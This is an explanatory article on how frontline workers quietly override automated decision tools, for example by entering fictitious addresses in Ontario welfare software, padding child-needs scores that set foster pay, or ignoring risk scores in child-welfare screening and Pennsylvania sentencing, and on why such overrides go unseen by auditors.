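# Informal frontline overrides of automated decisions as unrecorded oversight

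## What an unrecorded override is

An unrecorded override occurs when a frontline worker changes the outcome an automated system would have produced in a case, without leaving a usable trace in the records other people use to judge the system. Suppose a welfare office's software blocks payment when the address field is empty. A caseworker believes the law entitles a homeless client with no address to the payment anyway, so she enters a fictitious one and the money goes out. The file now shows a housed client whose application went through without trouble, so anyone who later checks how the software treats homeless applicants will not find his case.

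In *Displacement as Regulation*, Raso (2017) found that welfare caseworkers in Ontario learned to enter client data in ways that produced the decisions they thought right. Their colleagues knew all about the practice, but managers and auditors could not see it.

A tool is any automated system that produces a score, recommendation, alert, draft or decision about a case, whether it runs on fixed rules, statistics or machine learning. An override is a worker's act that makes the outcome of a case differ from what the tool's output would have produced if left alone. This includes acts that change the output itself. In the example above, the caseworker changed both the software's final output and the outcome, so the two agree. An override is recorded when the worker enters it in a field or log that evaluators can read. Evaluators are the developers, managers, auditors or regulators who judge the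 tool from its records. An override noted only by hand in a paper file that no evaluator opens is unrecorded. An override can be corrective, replacing a wrong output with a right outcome, or harmful, replacing a right output with a wrong outcome.

### Why frontline workers have room to override

The practice is older than software. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal with people directly and have substantial discretion in applying policy to them, such as police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. Discretion is the room a worker has, by rule or in practice, to decide a case on its particulars.

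Lipsky thought that managers often fail to curb discretion by writing more rules. Welfare regulations in his day were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so workers could consistently follow only the basic ones and had to choose which of the rest to invoke. Police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. Some of the work is also hard to reduce to rules. Written instructions can't cover how an officer should step into a hostile encounter, and people want a judge to respond to the particular offender as well as to the offence. A less flattering reason that discretion persists, according to Lipsky, is that it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which helps to keep the arrangement legitimate.

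Workers with this much latitude rarely have time to use it thoughtfully. Lipsky cites an observer of one criminal court who found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. People under that kind of pressure develop shortcuts, which, repeated over thousands of cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out", even if the legislature intended something else.

Two of his cases look much like the fictitious address. Rules barred US Veterans Administration hospitals from treating outpatients, with an exception called Pre-Bedcare for people who needed, for example, blood tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have also used the Pre-Bedcare list for patients who they thought needed treatment but not admission, since few people on it ever became inpatients. When the agency began to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme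 in five months while its Pre-Bedcare numbers fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the old list to the new one. Lipsky infers from this shift that the expected admissions had been a fiction. The evidence is indirect but hard to explain otherwise. Before the change, an administrator who saw only the lists might have concluded that the doctors were bad at predicting admissions.

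In New York, after the state imposed severe mandatory sentences for drug dealing, the district attorney Richard Kuh faced defendants such as methadone patients who had occasionally sold a dose, an offence with a minimum sentence of life imprisonment. He charged them with other offences whose punishments he thought fitted what they had done. This was input adjustment, which evidently does not require a computer. The worker enters or changes the facts of a case so that the system itself produces the outcome the worker wants.

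Staff have also used this latitude for worse ends. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Many employees wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white tenants who filled the better projects. They coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the exceptions generously, and found some people's files while leaving others lost. The integration plan failed. The veterans' case alone could therefore give too favourable a picture of informal overrides.

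### Whether software takes that room away

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", but within a few years the Dutch government had done so for student grants. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Grant officials had once known many of their students, and their judgement could be very personal. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s the official mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. From 1986 clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the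 student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call an office at that stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data and no official handles individual cases. The software ran on fixed rules, essentially decision trees built from legislation. On their account, discretion passes to the system designers, who decide once, for everybody, what a vague term in the statute means. For example, designers of the grants system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

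Later researchers have disagreed about how much discretion frontline workers lose to technology. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, distinguishes the "curtailment thesis", on which technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion, from the "enablement thesis", which stresses what technology provides to frontline workers. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, suggest why discretion might move instead of vanishing. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them considerable power that nobody had planned. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect the same around automated systems, because neither a rule-based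 program nor a trained machine-learning model can reconsider its own criteria when an unusual case arises, so human judgement is concentrated where such cases occur. The paper adds that this work easily goes unrecognised, because the formal rules make the system look effective and impartial without it.

Much of this dispute arises because people have different offices in mind. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to agencies that process large numbers of formal transactions, and expressly exclude teachers, health workers and judges. If applicants enter their own data and a computer decides, no caseworker is left to override anything. But a worker who still enters the data or signs the decision can use discretion in doing so, and a researcher who counts only the options on the worker's screen will miss it. Recent fieldwork gives this reading some support. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found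 that frontline workers made only partial use of a digital tool and favoured their traditional dealings with clients. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months in a US child-welfare agency that used four algorithms. They concluded that relying on algorithms to serve bureaucratic processes can damage workers' discretion, while algorithms that those processes fully support can help it.

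### What research on automation adds

Engineers and psychologists instead asked when people rely on machines too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed this work and sorted it under four terms. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. It drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

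Two tendencies lie behind such failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when following it would give better results. Office workers also show automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis report a finding by Groothuis and Svensson that civil servants made most of their errors where an expert system gave incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily.

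Disuse can begin for a sensible reason. Parasuraman and Riley write that it often results from false alarms, which become more frequent when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a condition affects one case in 1,000, and an alarm detects every real case but also goes off in 5 percent of healthy ones. In 1,000 cases it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. A worker who learns to dismiss the alarm will be right nearly every time but will also miss the real case.

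These categories are useful, but applying them requires knowing whether the tool was right and whether the worker followed it. Input adjustment hides whether the worker followed it. The caseworker in the fictitious address example rejected the software's treatment of her client, but the log shows a decision that went through unchanged, so an evaluator would classify it as use. If an audit later found the payment improper, the evaluator might well blame automation bias, even though the caseworker had deliberately worked around the software.

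### How a workaround arises

A workaround is an informal departure from the prescribed way of using a system, made to get the work done. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) sets out to explain how people come to make one, drawing on published examples from hospitals, sales offices, public agencies and elsewhere. The sequence starts with an existing way of working, shaped by what managers and designers intended and by what workers want. An obstacle then gets in the way of a goal. A worker who knows enough about the system thinks of ways round the obstacle, weighs their drawbacks, benefits and risks, and picks one or gives up. If she goes ahead, the workaround affects her own work first and then perhaps people elsewhere who rely on the same data.

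The caseworker fits this easily. Her obstacle is the empty field, and her goal is to get the client paid. She has to know that the software will accept any plausible address and consider whether anybody checks addresses and whether she can defend typing a false one. The entry takes seconds. The client gets his money, and the office's housing data become slightly wrong.

In Alter's model, monitoring matters at the weighing stage because it affects the chance that someone will detect the workaround. The checks that might reveal overrides therefore also influence which kind workers choose, which complicates any attempt to count them. A workaround may begin as an improvisation, within days or weeks become a routine that colleagues share, and after months or years prompt a planned change to the system, though many never reach that stage.

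Alter's model is better as a description than as a tested theory. He built it to fit the examples he had found, and he found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then dropped. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, also show that researchers have applied the word "workaround" to different things, which makes their results hard to pool.

For the same reason, it helps to distinguish workarounds from overrides. Alter cites social workers who typed families' contact details at the top of case reports to avoid clicking through to the proper module. This workaround changed no decision. A judge who openly departs from a risk score, as the law allows, has overridden it without working around anything. Some acts are both. Alter also cites nursing homes where an ordering system blocked excessive doses of medication to protect patients. Staff entered the same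 drug several times to reach the full amount ordered, instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or physician.

### Four forms and two claims

Overrides take four main forms, and what an evaluator can find afterwards depends heavily on the form.

| Form | Example | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | A caseworker enters a fictitious address | Output and outcome agree; the false entry looks like an ordinary fact |
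| Ignore the output | A judge releases a defendant with a high risk score | A mismatch, if someone stores both score and decision; often no reason for it |
| Bypass a step | A clinician uses emergency mode, with no emergency, to skip a security check | A gap, or a record of an emergency that never happened |
| Correct a draft | A doctor rewrites a sentence in a machine-written note | The final text alone, unless the software keeps the draft |

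The form an override takes depends partly on the kind of tool. Input adjustment works best with fixed rules, because a worker can learn exactly which entry produces which result. When the score comes from a model trained on data, she may not know which field to change, so ignoring the output is easier. Correcting a draft matters most with newer systems that write text.

People who study unrecorded overrides make two claims about them. The first is that workers catch some of the tool's errors before they reach anyone, but this contribution to safety goes uncounted and people credit the tool. The second is that the overrides hide failures from evaluators, so nobody repairs them. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), who watched and interviewed 47 physicians, nurses and clerks at a Dutch university hospital, acknowledge both effects in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record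 System Usage*. They note that workarounds can make patients safer, as when a clinician overrides an alert to give critical medication quickly. They also warn that when staff work around a problem instead of reporting it, the system's designers don't learn of it. Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, describe workarounds as both a risk to patients and a source of feedback, though feedback helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

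Both claims can be true of a single act. Blijleven and colleagues list, among other obstacles, an ordering menu that offered prednisone at 2.5 mg or 5 mg when the prescription called for 3.75 mg. A physician who finds another way to get the patient the right dose protects that patient but also removes one reason to fix the menu.

Either claim could be false, or true only in some workplaces. The first depends on corrective overrides doing more good than harmful ones do damage, which there is reason to doubt. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined the evidence behind laws that require a person to oversee such tools and concluded that people cannot reliably do what those laws ask. Informal overrides are not quite the same, because the worker has chosen to step in, often after meeting the client and learning something that is not in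 the data, but the nursing-home staff also chose to step in. The second claim is weaker where evaluators learn about failures in other ways, such as through complaints or appeals, and stronger where the override leaves the client with nothing to complain about.

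## How workers change the data to change the decision

When workers adjust the inputs, the tool issues the decision they wanted, so clients have little reason to complain and evaluators have little reason to look. This works because most case-management software has only the information about a client that somebody types in.

The software won't process a case until the worker enters information such as an address, a date or a rating. She can foresee from past cases what decision the true facts would produce, and she thinks it would be wrong, so she enters something else. The software then applies its rules correctly to the altered entry. An evaluator who checks the decision against the data will find no fault, because that check doesn't show whether the data match the client's circumstances.

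### Welfare software in Ontario

In November 2014 Ontario's welfare offices switched overnight to new software, the Social Assistance Management System (SAMS). The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reported in *SAMS* (2015) that about 11,000 staff relied on the software to pay some $6.6 billion a year to about 900,000 people.

SAMS applies fixed rules to details the caseworker enters, such as age, income and family status. It determines eligibility, calculates the benefit, issues the payment and generates a letter about the result. Under Ontario Works, the general welfare programme, net assets (excluding a home and a car) had to be below $2,500 for a single person or $5,000 for someone with a spouse. A client with $3,000 in savings and a live-in partner with no assets could therefore pass or fail the asset test depending on whether the caseworker entered the partner as a spouse.

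In Raso's study of the programme, caseworkers used their judgement when entering data, although software like this could have reduced them to data-entry clerks. A caseworker can adjust an entry in three main ways.

The simplest way is to enter a placeholder. SAMS would not accept a family's application without a school name for every child, even those too young for school, so caseworkers typed "fake school". They also invented addresses for people who were homeless or moved often. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario classed both problems as design flaws rather than defects, because the software was working as designed. Repairing all 771 serious defects outstanding in July 2015 would therefore have left both in place. An evaluator could get a fair count of the families affected by searching the school field for "fake school", but invented addresses are harder to find because they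 look like real ones.

A caseworker can also move a date forward or back. Many welfare rules depend on when something happened, such as when a person applied or when a partner moved out, so a different date can change the decision while everything else in the file stays true.

The remaining technique is to put a need in whichever category will cover it. Ontario Works paid allowances for basic needs and shelter, separate benefits for particular needs such as special diets, and certain expenses, including some related to employment. If a client needs winter boots and the caseworker describes them as clothing, she may have to buy them out of her basic allowance, but if she is looking for outdoor work, they might count as an employment expense. This technique is the hardest to detect and the hardest to call dishonest, because both descriptions could be accurate and the file may contain no false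 statement.

### What an auditor would see

Suppose a benefit is worth $600 a month, or $20 a day in April, and policy entitles people to it from the day they first contact the office. The software counts from the date of the appointment unless somebody changes it. Client A loses her job, phones on 3 April and gets the first free appointment, on 24 April. If her caseworker leaves the date alone, the software will pay her $140 for seven days. The caseworker changes it to 3 April, and the software pays $560 for 28 days. Now suppose a colleague also changes the date from 24 April to 3 April for client B, a friend of his who first contacted the office on 24 April. The software pays client B for 28 days too, although policy allows only seven.

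| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 3 April | 24 April |
| Start date if nobody changes it | 24 April | 24 April |
| Payment for April on that date | $140 | $140 |
| Start date the caseworker enters | 3 April | 3 April |
| Payment the software issues | $560 | $560 |
| Payment the policy allows | $560 | $140 |
| What the file shows an auditor | Start date 3 April, payment correct | Start date 3 April, payment correct |

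The override for client A is corrective, but the one for client B gives away $420. An auditor who recalculates the payments will pass both files. To tell them apart, the auditor would need a record that neither caseworker had altered, such as the office's phone log.

A written note could also have explained the change, but caseworkers had little time to write one. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, entering an address took about ten minutes, five times as long as before, because caseworkers had to enter it on 38 screens. One office timed its staff and found that, seven months after the launch, essential daily tasks took almost twice as long as under the old software.

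Yet the provincial auditors did find out about the fake schools and fictitious addresses. They visited nine welfare and disability offices and interviewed frontline workers, who told them about their difficulties with the software. Raso's finding that auditors could not see the practice therefore applies best to auditors who work from the files. People who visit an office and ask can learn that caseworkers adjust entries, although even they will struggle to determine how often or in which cases.

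The ministry in charge of SAMS had a similar problem with overrides it had designed itself. By October 2015, the software's defects had caused about $140 million in calculation errors, made up of $89 million in potential overpayments and $51 million in potential underpayments. The ministry had given caseworkers manual workarounds for issuing the correct amount. In the auditors' example, SAMS calculates a client's monthly benefit as $570 when it should be $600, and a caseworker who notices can use a workaround to pay her the missing $30. But once somebody fixes the defect, SAMS recalculates the old benefit and shows that she was underpaid by $30. If it then corrects the payment automatically, she will get the $30 twice.

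The ministry could not confirm whether caseworkers had used the workarounds every time, so it did not know how much of the $140 million they had already corrected. It suspended the automatic corrections and planned to have caseworkers review them by hand, but had not set a start date. The auditors warned that people whose underpayments nobody had noticed might never get their money. Caseworkers had made these overrides openly and under instructions, but the overrides went uncounted because nobody had built a reliable way to record them.

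### A needs assessment that sets foster parents' pay

Workers have far more room to adjust a rating of how troubled a child is than an address or a date, which is, at least in principle, either true or false. Saxena and Guha (2023) found this in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a two-year study of a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin. The agency is part of the same child-welfare system that Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues studied for eight months. For the two-year study, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced, about how the agency's tools affected their decisions.

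The tool that caused the most trouble was built on CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item assessment. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child share what they knew and plan the child's care. The state instead fed caseworkers' ratings into an algorithm that recommended mental-health services, chose a level of foster care from 1 to 5 and calculated what the state would pay the foster parents. Caseworkers entered the ratings within 30 days of a child's entering the system or moving to a new home, and again every six months. The information came from the foster parents, whose income depended on the result.

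Foster parents were paid more for children with higher needs, and both they and the caseworkers knew it. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers thought the usual rate was too low, so they raised scores to keep foster parents from giving up a child who would then have to move again. Reassessments every six months added to the pressure. If a child became calmer because the foster parents had taken her to therapy and filled her week with activities, her score fell and so did their pay. According to one supervisor, other foster parents expected the same pay for each new child. Someone who had received $1,500 would ask for $1,500 again, and case managers felt pressed to find the scores that produced it.

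Staff also changed scores for reasons other than money. CANS covered only the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days, so staff edited scores in advance to account for needs they could foresee. A permanency consultant, whose job is to help find children a lasting home, described a child who went into manic depression every year around the holidays, when one of the foster parents had to leave work to provide full-time care. In other cases the algorithm recommended a residential care centre that had no openings. Staff then changed the scores to fit a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child, presumably by understating the child's needs.

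The scores that raised foster parents' pay also triggered services. Saxena and Guha report that the agency was therefore sending some children to individual therapy they did not necessarily need, and that the data no longer reflected children's real mental-health needs. If the ordinary rate really was too low to keep a child in a good home, padding the scores fixed that problem, but the same override could harm the child by leading to unneeded therapy.

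Evaluators can't assume that everybody exaggerates and mark all the scores down, because people edited them in both directions and for different reasons. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which clinical therapists detected mental-health needs more often than caseworkers did. The therapists had medical training, but they also earned money from treating the needs they found, while for caseworkers each new need meant more appointments to arrange. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the rate without attracting attention, so the size of an adjustment probably depended partly on who had trained the caseworker.

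Saxena and Guha conclude that transparency helped caseworkers manipulate the CANS calculation, because they could see every item that went into it. Designers often recommend showing workers how a tool reaches its result so that they can judge when to trust it, but workers who also supply the data can use that information to work out what to change.

The agency also had its own tool, 7ei. Staff met to score a case on seven aspects of trauma and care, and supervisors watched whether the scores improved over time. The scores did not determine anyone's pay or where a child would live. Saxena and Guha describe no editing of 7ei scores like the editing of CANS, and staff generally liked the tool. The agency provided extensive training and regular group meetings for 7ei, so comparing the two tools does not isolate the effect of money. Still, the comparison suggests that people adjust a tool's inputs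 more because of what its output controls than because it is automated.

### Homelessness services and newer tools

*Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026) examines similar work in other Canadian services, covering child welfare and organisations that serve homeless people. It draws on observation and focus groups with 25 participants, and uses institutional ethnography, a method that starts from what people do at work each day and traces how forms, databases and rules written elsewhere shape it. The method suits the study of input adjustment, because an observer has to know both what the client told the worker and what the worker then entered.

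Another Canadian study, *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), examines how frontline staff in Toronto's homelessness system handle data, and criticises AI developers for undervaluing this work. It argues that developers make assumptions about how the data came about and then validate their models with goodness-of-fit measures, which test how closely a model matches the recorded data. This is a problem when scores are padded, as with CANS, because a model trained to predict them could fit very well by learning which foster parents bargain hardest.

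Workers would probably find a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs harder to manipulate than SAMS or CANS. But altered data could carry over to newer systems more easily than the technique of altering it, because developers can train a model on old files even if no one can manipulate the model afterwards.

### Falsification and the case for it

A caseworker who types in a made-up address is entering a false statement in a government record, however good her reasons. The statement stays there after she changes jobs, and her successor may take it for a lie by the client. The client probably can't explain it, because neither benefit recipients nor managers in Raso's study could see how caseworkers manipulated the software. SAMS also generated letters telling people about changes in their benefits, and a letter sent to an invented address will not reach them.

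When everybody regards false entries as normal, dishonest ones can also become harder to notice. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that caseworkers could open any of roughly 900,000 client files and change the person's benefits or bank account number, even after the ministry believed it had closed this gap. The auditors were worried about fraud, not about fake schools. But in an office where staff routinely enter false information, a supervisor has less reason to suspect a strange entry.

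Caseworkers probably did not have time to make this effort for every client, since simple tasks took twice as long as before. A client's payment may then depend on whether she has an experienced caseworker, or on whether that caseworker likes her and has time to spare. The Boston housing staff, for example, coached only the applicants they favoured. Clients who miss out will not know that someone else in the same circumstances got a different result.

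The main reply is that the entries often restored what the law allowed. This is very persuasive for "fake school". A family can qualify for welfare without its two-year-old being in school, and the form asked for a school's name because it was badly designed. If the caseworker had left the field blank to keep the record accurate, the software would have held up a legitimate application. The same is true for a homeless client who is entitled to benefits but has no address to enter. In such cases the designers left the caseworker to choose between a false record and a wrong decision, and it is hard to see why she should have chosen the wrong decision.

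The reply gets weaker the more the decision depends on the worker's own judgement. Raso claims that caseworkers produced decisions closer to *their interpretation* of clients' needs and of welfare law. An interpretation can be mistaken. If the caseworker had entered the plain facts and let the software refuse the claim, the client could have disputed the refusal, and somebody would have had to decide which reading of the rule was right. A successful adjustment spares the client that delay, which may matter a great deal to someone with no money for rent, but it leaves no refusal to dispute, so nobody tests the caseworker's reading of the law.

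At the Wisconsin agency, a programme director denied that staff were gaming the algorithm. She argued that government policy is contradictory, that CANS is basically policy, and that the staff's job is to "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". Saxena and Guha are sympathetic. They describe how new staff learn the technique as "gamification", but prefer to call the practice itself "repair work", meaning the extra labour of fixing what the tool has disrupted. That term seems right for the child who fell ill every holiday season, since the staff knew something true that the assessment could not capture. It is much less convincing when a foster parent wants $1,500 because that was the payment for the last child.

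## How workers set a score aside without saying so

When a tool only gives advice, workers who disagree with it don't need to change the data. A caseworker can open the score, as office policy requires, and then do what she was going to do anyway. A log of who opened which score will still record her as having used the tool.

Whether a worker has overridden a score depends on what following it would have meant. For example, a child-welfare tool might score each report of abuse from 1 to 20 and leave the decision to staff. Closing a report that scored 19 goes against the tool on almost any reading, but closing one that scored 11 may or may not, because nobody has settled what staff should do with an 11.

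*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "symbolic compliance" for when officials consult a score because the rules require it but don't treat it as important to the decision. Researchers can rarely watch this happen, but Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of the meetings in which caseworkers opened the scores.

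### Filmed meetings in Douglas County

In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, small teams of caseworkers and supervisors meet to decide whether to assign each new report of child abuse or neglect for investigation or screen it out, which means the county takes no further action. In February 2019 the county gave them a statistical model, trained on past records, that produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The model uses 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefits data but nothing from the new report. At the time of the study, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance.

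The tool's builders, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, had scored old reports and found that staff were screening out many of the highest-risk children and investigating many of the lowest-risk ones (*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019). People involved in the design worried, however, that a team that saw a high score first would send out an investigator without further thought. In a four-week trial, the county tried showing the score before and after the team's decision, then chose to have teams decide first. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, but it means a score can change the outcome only if a team is willing to reverse its decision.

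As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and agreed to film the meetings. Of 52 filmed meetings, 41 produced usable recordings, covering 207 reports. Teams averaged about 12 minutes per report. Eiermann and colleagues sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes and tested whether the scores were associated with the decisions.

When a score matched what the team had decided, caseworkers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers did not see anyone question such a score.

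Scores in the middle of the range gave little help to people who had to choose between two options. One team, unsure about a complicated report, opened the score and found an 8, which didn't help them decide. A caseworker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were likely to be removed from home. A team could have used that percentage to set a threshold for investigating, but the transcripts show no team doing so.

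When a score clearly conflicted with their own judgment, caseworkers looked for faults in the score. They argued that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and child-protection staff had already investigated them. Teams defended four other screen-outs by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or that the parents already had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

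Some of these arguments were good. A team that has just read about a child's injury knows something the model cannot take into account, and the county's trainers had told staff this. Eiermann and colleagues note that newer AI tools may be able to analyse written descriptions of the allegations, which would weaken this objection. Other arguments were guesses about how the model worked, and some were wrong. One caseworker reasoned that a score was probably low because the only thing in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records.

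Caseworkers also applied the good arguments unevenly. Low scores that supported a screen-out left out the new report just as high scores did, but caseworkers raised the omission only when they disagreed with the result. A busy team has less reason to examine a score that confirms its view. But a team that used scores this way would get reassurance from them when it was wrong, and very little correction.

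Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After they saw the score of 16, a caseworker pressed the others to take seriously the possibility that abuse had caused the child's lacerations, which nobody could rule out. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After they saw the score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two.

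A logistic regression of decisions on scores is consistent with this. The coefficient was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, so each extra point went with roughly 2 percent lower odds of an investigation, a difference well within chance. But the sample was small, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, a child with a score of 20 would have about three times the odds of an investigation that a child with a score of 1 had. The result therefore rules out workers following the scores closely, but not a moderate influence. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to scores in the larger trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The two reversals in the transcripts went in the same direction.

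Staff had expected the scores to influence them more. About three months before the launch, Vaithianathan and colleagues ran mock meetings with old reports, and participants strongly agreed that the scores helped them to think more critically. Several times they described how their thinking would have differed without the score. They were probably sincere, but their answers to organisers in a rehearsal are a poor guide to what they will do when they have 12 minutes to consider a real family.

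Caseworkers followed the procedure closely and did not oppose the model in principle or treat it as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tool was new, or because caseworkers have shorter careers and a weaker institutional position than the judges at parole hearings.

The evidence comes from one county soon after it launched the tool, which it has since updated. Caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them and may have taken more care over the score than usual, although they didn't know what questions the researchers would ask. The method also works only where people decide aloud and in groups. In US pretrial hearings, a judge can dismiss a risk score without explaining the choice to a colleague. These hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025).

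### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Unlike the caseworkers in Douglas County, who looked at their scores, some judges in Pennsylvania did not know they were receiving the output of a risk tool. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. According to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment*, a 2010 law required the commission to adopt a risk tool for sentencing, and the tool took effect on 1 July 2020.

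The tool is much simpler than the one in Douglas County. It adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate the risk of reconviction within three years of release. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. Totals run from 0 to 18, but judges never see them. If the defendant counts as low or high risk, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form. Otherwise, "NA" appears. The commission intended "Additional Information" to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might help the judge identify people suited to alternative sentences.

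The result appears on the form automatically, so a record of deliveries would suggest that judges had it in every eligible case. Only two of the 15 judges told Pruss they regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Another judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts and the commission worked. The tool was supposed to influence whether judges ordered pre-sentence reports, but judges already had settled habits, which differed between counties, and none wanted to change them. Some ordered a report for every trial case, while others almost never did. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant.

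The commission had also made the tool less informative in response to public criticism. Between 2017 and 2019, it received more than 100 public testimonies, which were overwhelmingly negative. Many of the people who testified were concerned that the tool would worsen racial bias. The commission gradually removed the most controversial parts, including the display of the risk score. These changes made the tool less objectionable but left judges with almost nothing to use.

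Poor communication also contributed. The pandemic disrupted the commission's information campaign, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. Pruss doubts that better training sessions alone would have helped, since one judge was attending a judicial education session by video while being interviewed.

Simple distrust of algorithms does not explain much of the judges' behavior. A slight majority supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, and most reported following the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. About half worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one spoke of being "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but these objections usually came up later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about other concerns.

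One objection to the advice was that ordering a pre-sentence report, which can take 60 days or more, could keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer while he waited for a short sentence. A judge who declined to order one for that reason was arguably protecting the people the tool was meant to help, but the record would look the same as if the judge had never noticed the box.

The commission had the tool audited before the launch. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assessed its accuracy and fairness, and the commission followed their advice not to use a separate scale for violent crime that produced too many false positives. The audit also projected that counties would order pre-sentence reports at more similar rates, assuming judges ordered them whenever the tool advised it. The Pennsylvania Code required the commission to analyse the tool's effects after its first year. Its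 initial analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports and no effect on sentencing. Even an accurate prediction of reconviction can't affect a sentence if the judge doesn't read it.

The main finding holds even though Pruss argues for abolishing such tools and only 17 percent of the judges she approached took part. The judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about risk tools than most, and some others declined because they knew too little about this one, so the interviews may well understate how many judges ignored it. Figures from the commission that spent a decade producing the tool also support the finding.

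### Police and court staff who pushed back

Some workers ignore or undermine tools to defend their position. For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. People in both places resented predictive algorithms because they feared the tools would erode their professional skills and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted through foot-dragging, which means delaying or avoiding using the tools, and through data obfuscation, which Pruss describes as manipulating a system's data to make it useless.

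Obfuscation resembles the way the Ontario caseworkers adjusted inputs, but the caseworkers needed the software to work properly on what they had entered. Staff who obfuscate data want to make the system less useful to anyone who relies on it, including managers who might use it to monitor them. This resistance is harder for an evaluator to detect, because staff have spoiled the data that would reveal it.

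*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017), an earlier comparison of criminal courts with web journalism, also found foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Open critique gives managers a chance to learn that something is wrong, but foot-dragging and gaming can leave them with a tool that appears to be in use and has little effect. Christin calls this gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling".

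Pruss found that this explanation only partly fitted her interviews. Brayne and Christin had seen the strongest resistance where managers also used the tools to monitor staff, which was not happening in Pennsylvania. Some judges, particularly in Philadelphia, were hostile to any limit on their discretion, but most wanted more data at sentencing. Her interviews did support another of Brayne and Christin's claims, that predictive tools shift discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. Probation officers had great latitude in preparing pre-sentence reports, and in one county the reports recommended a specific sentence.

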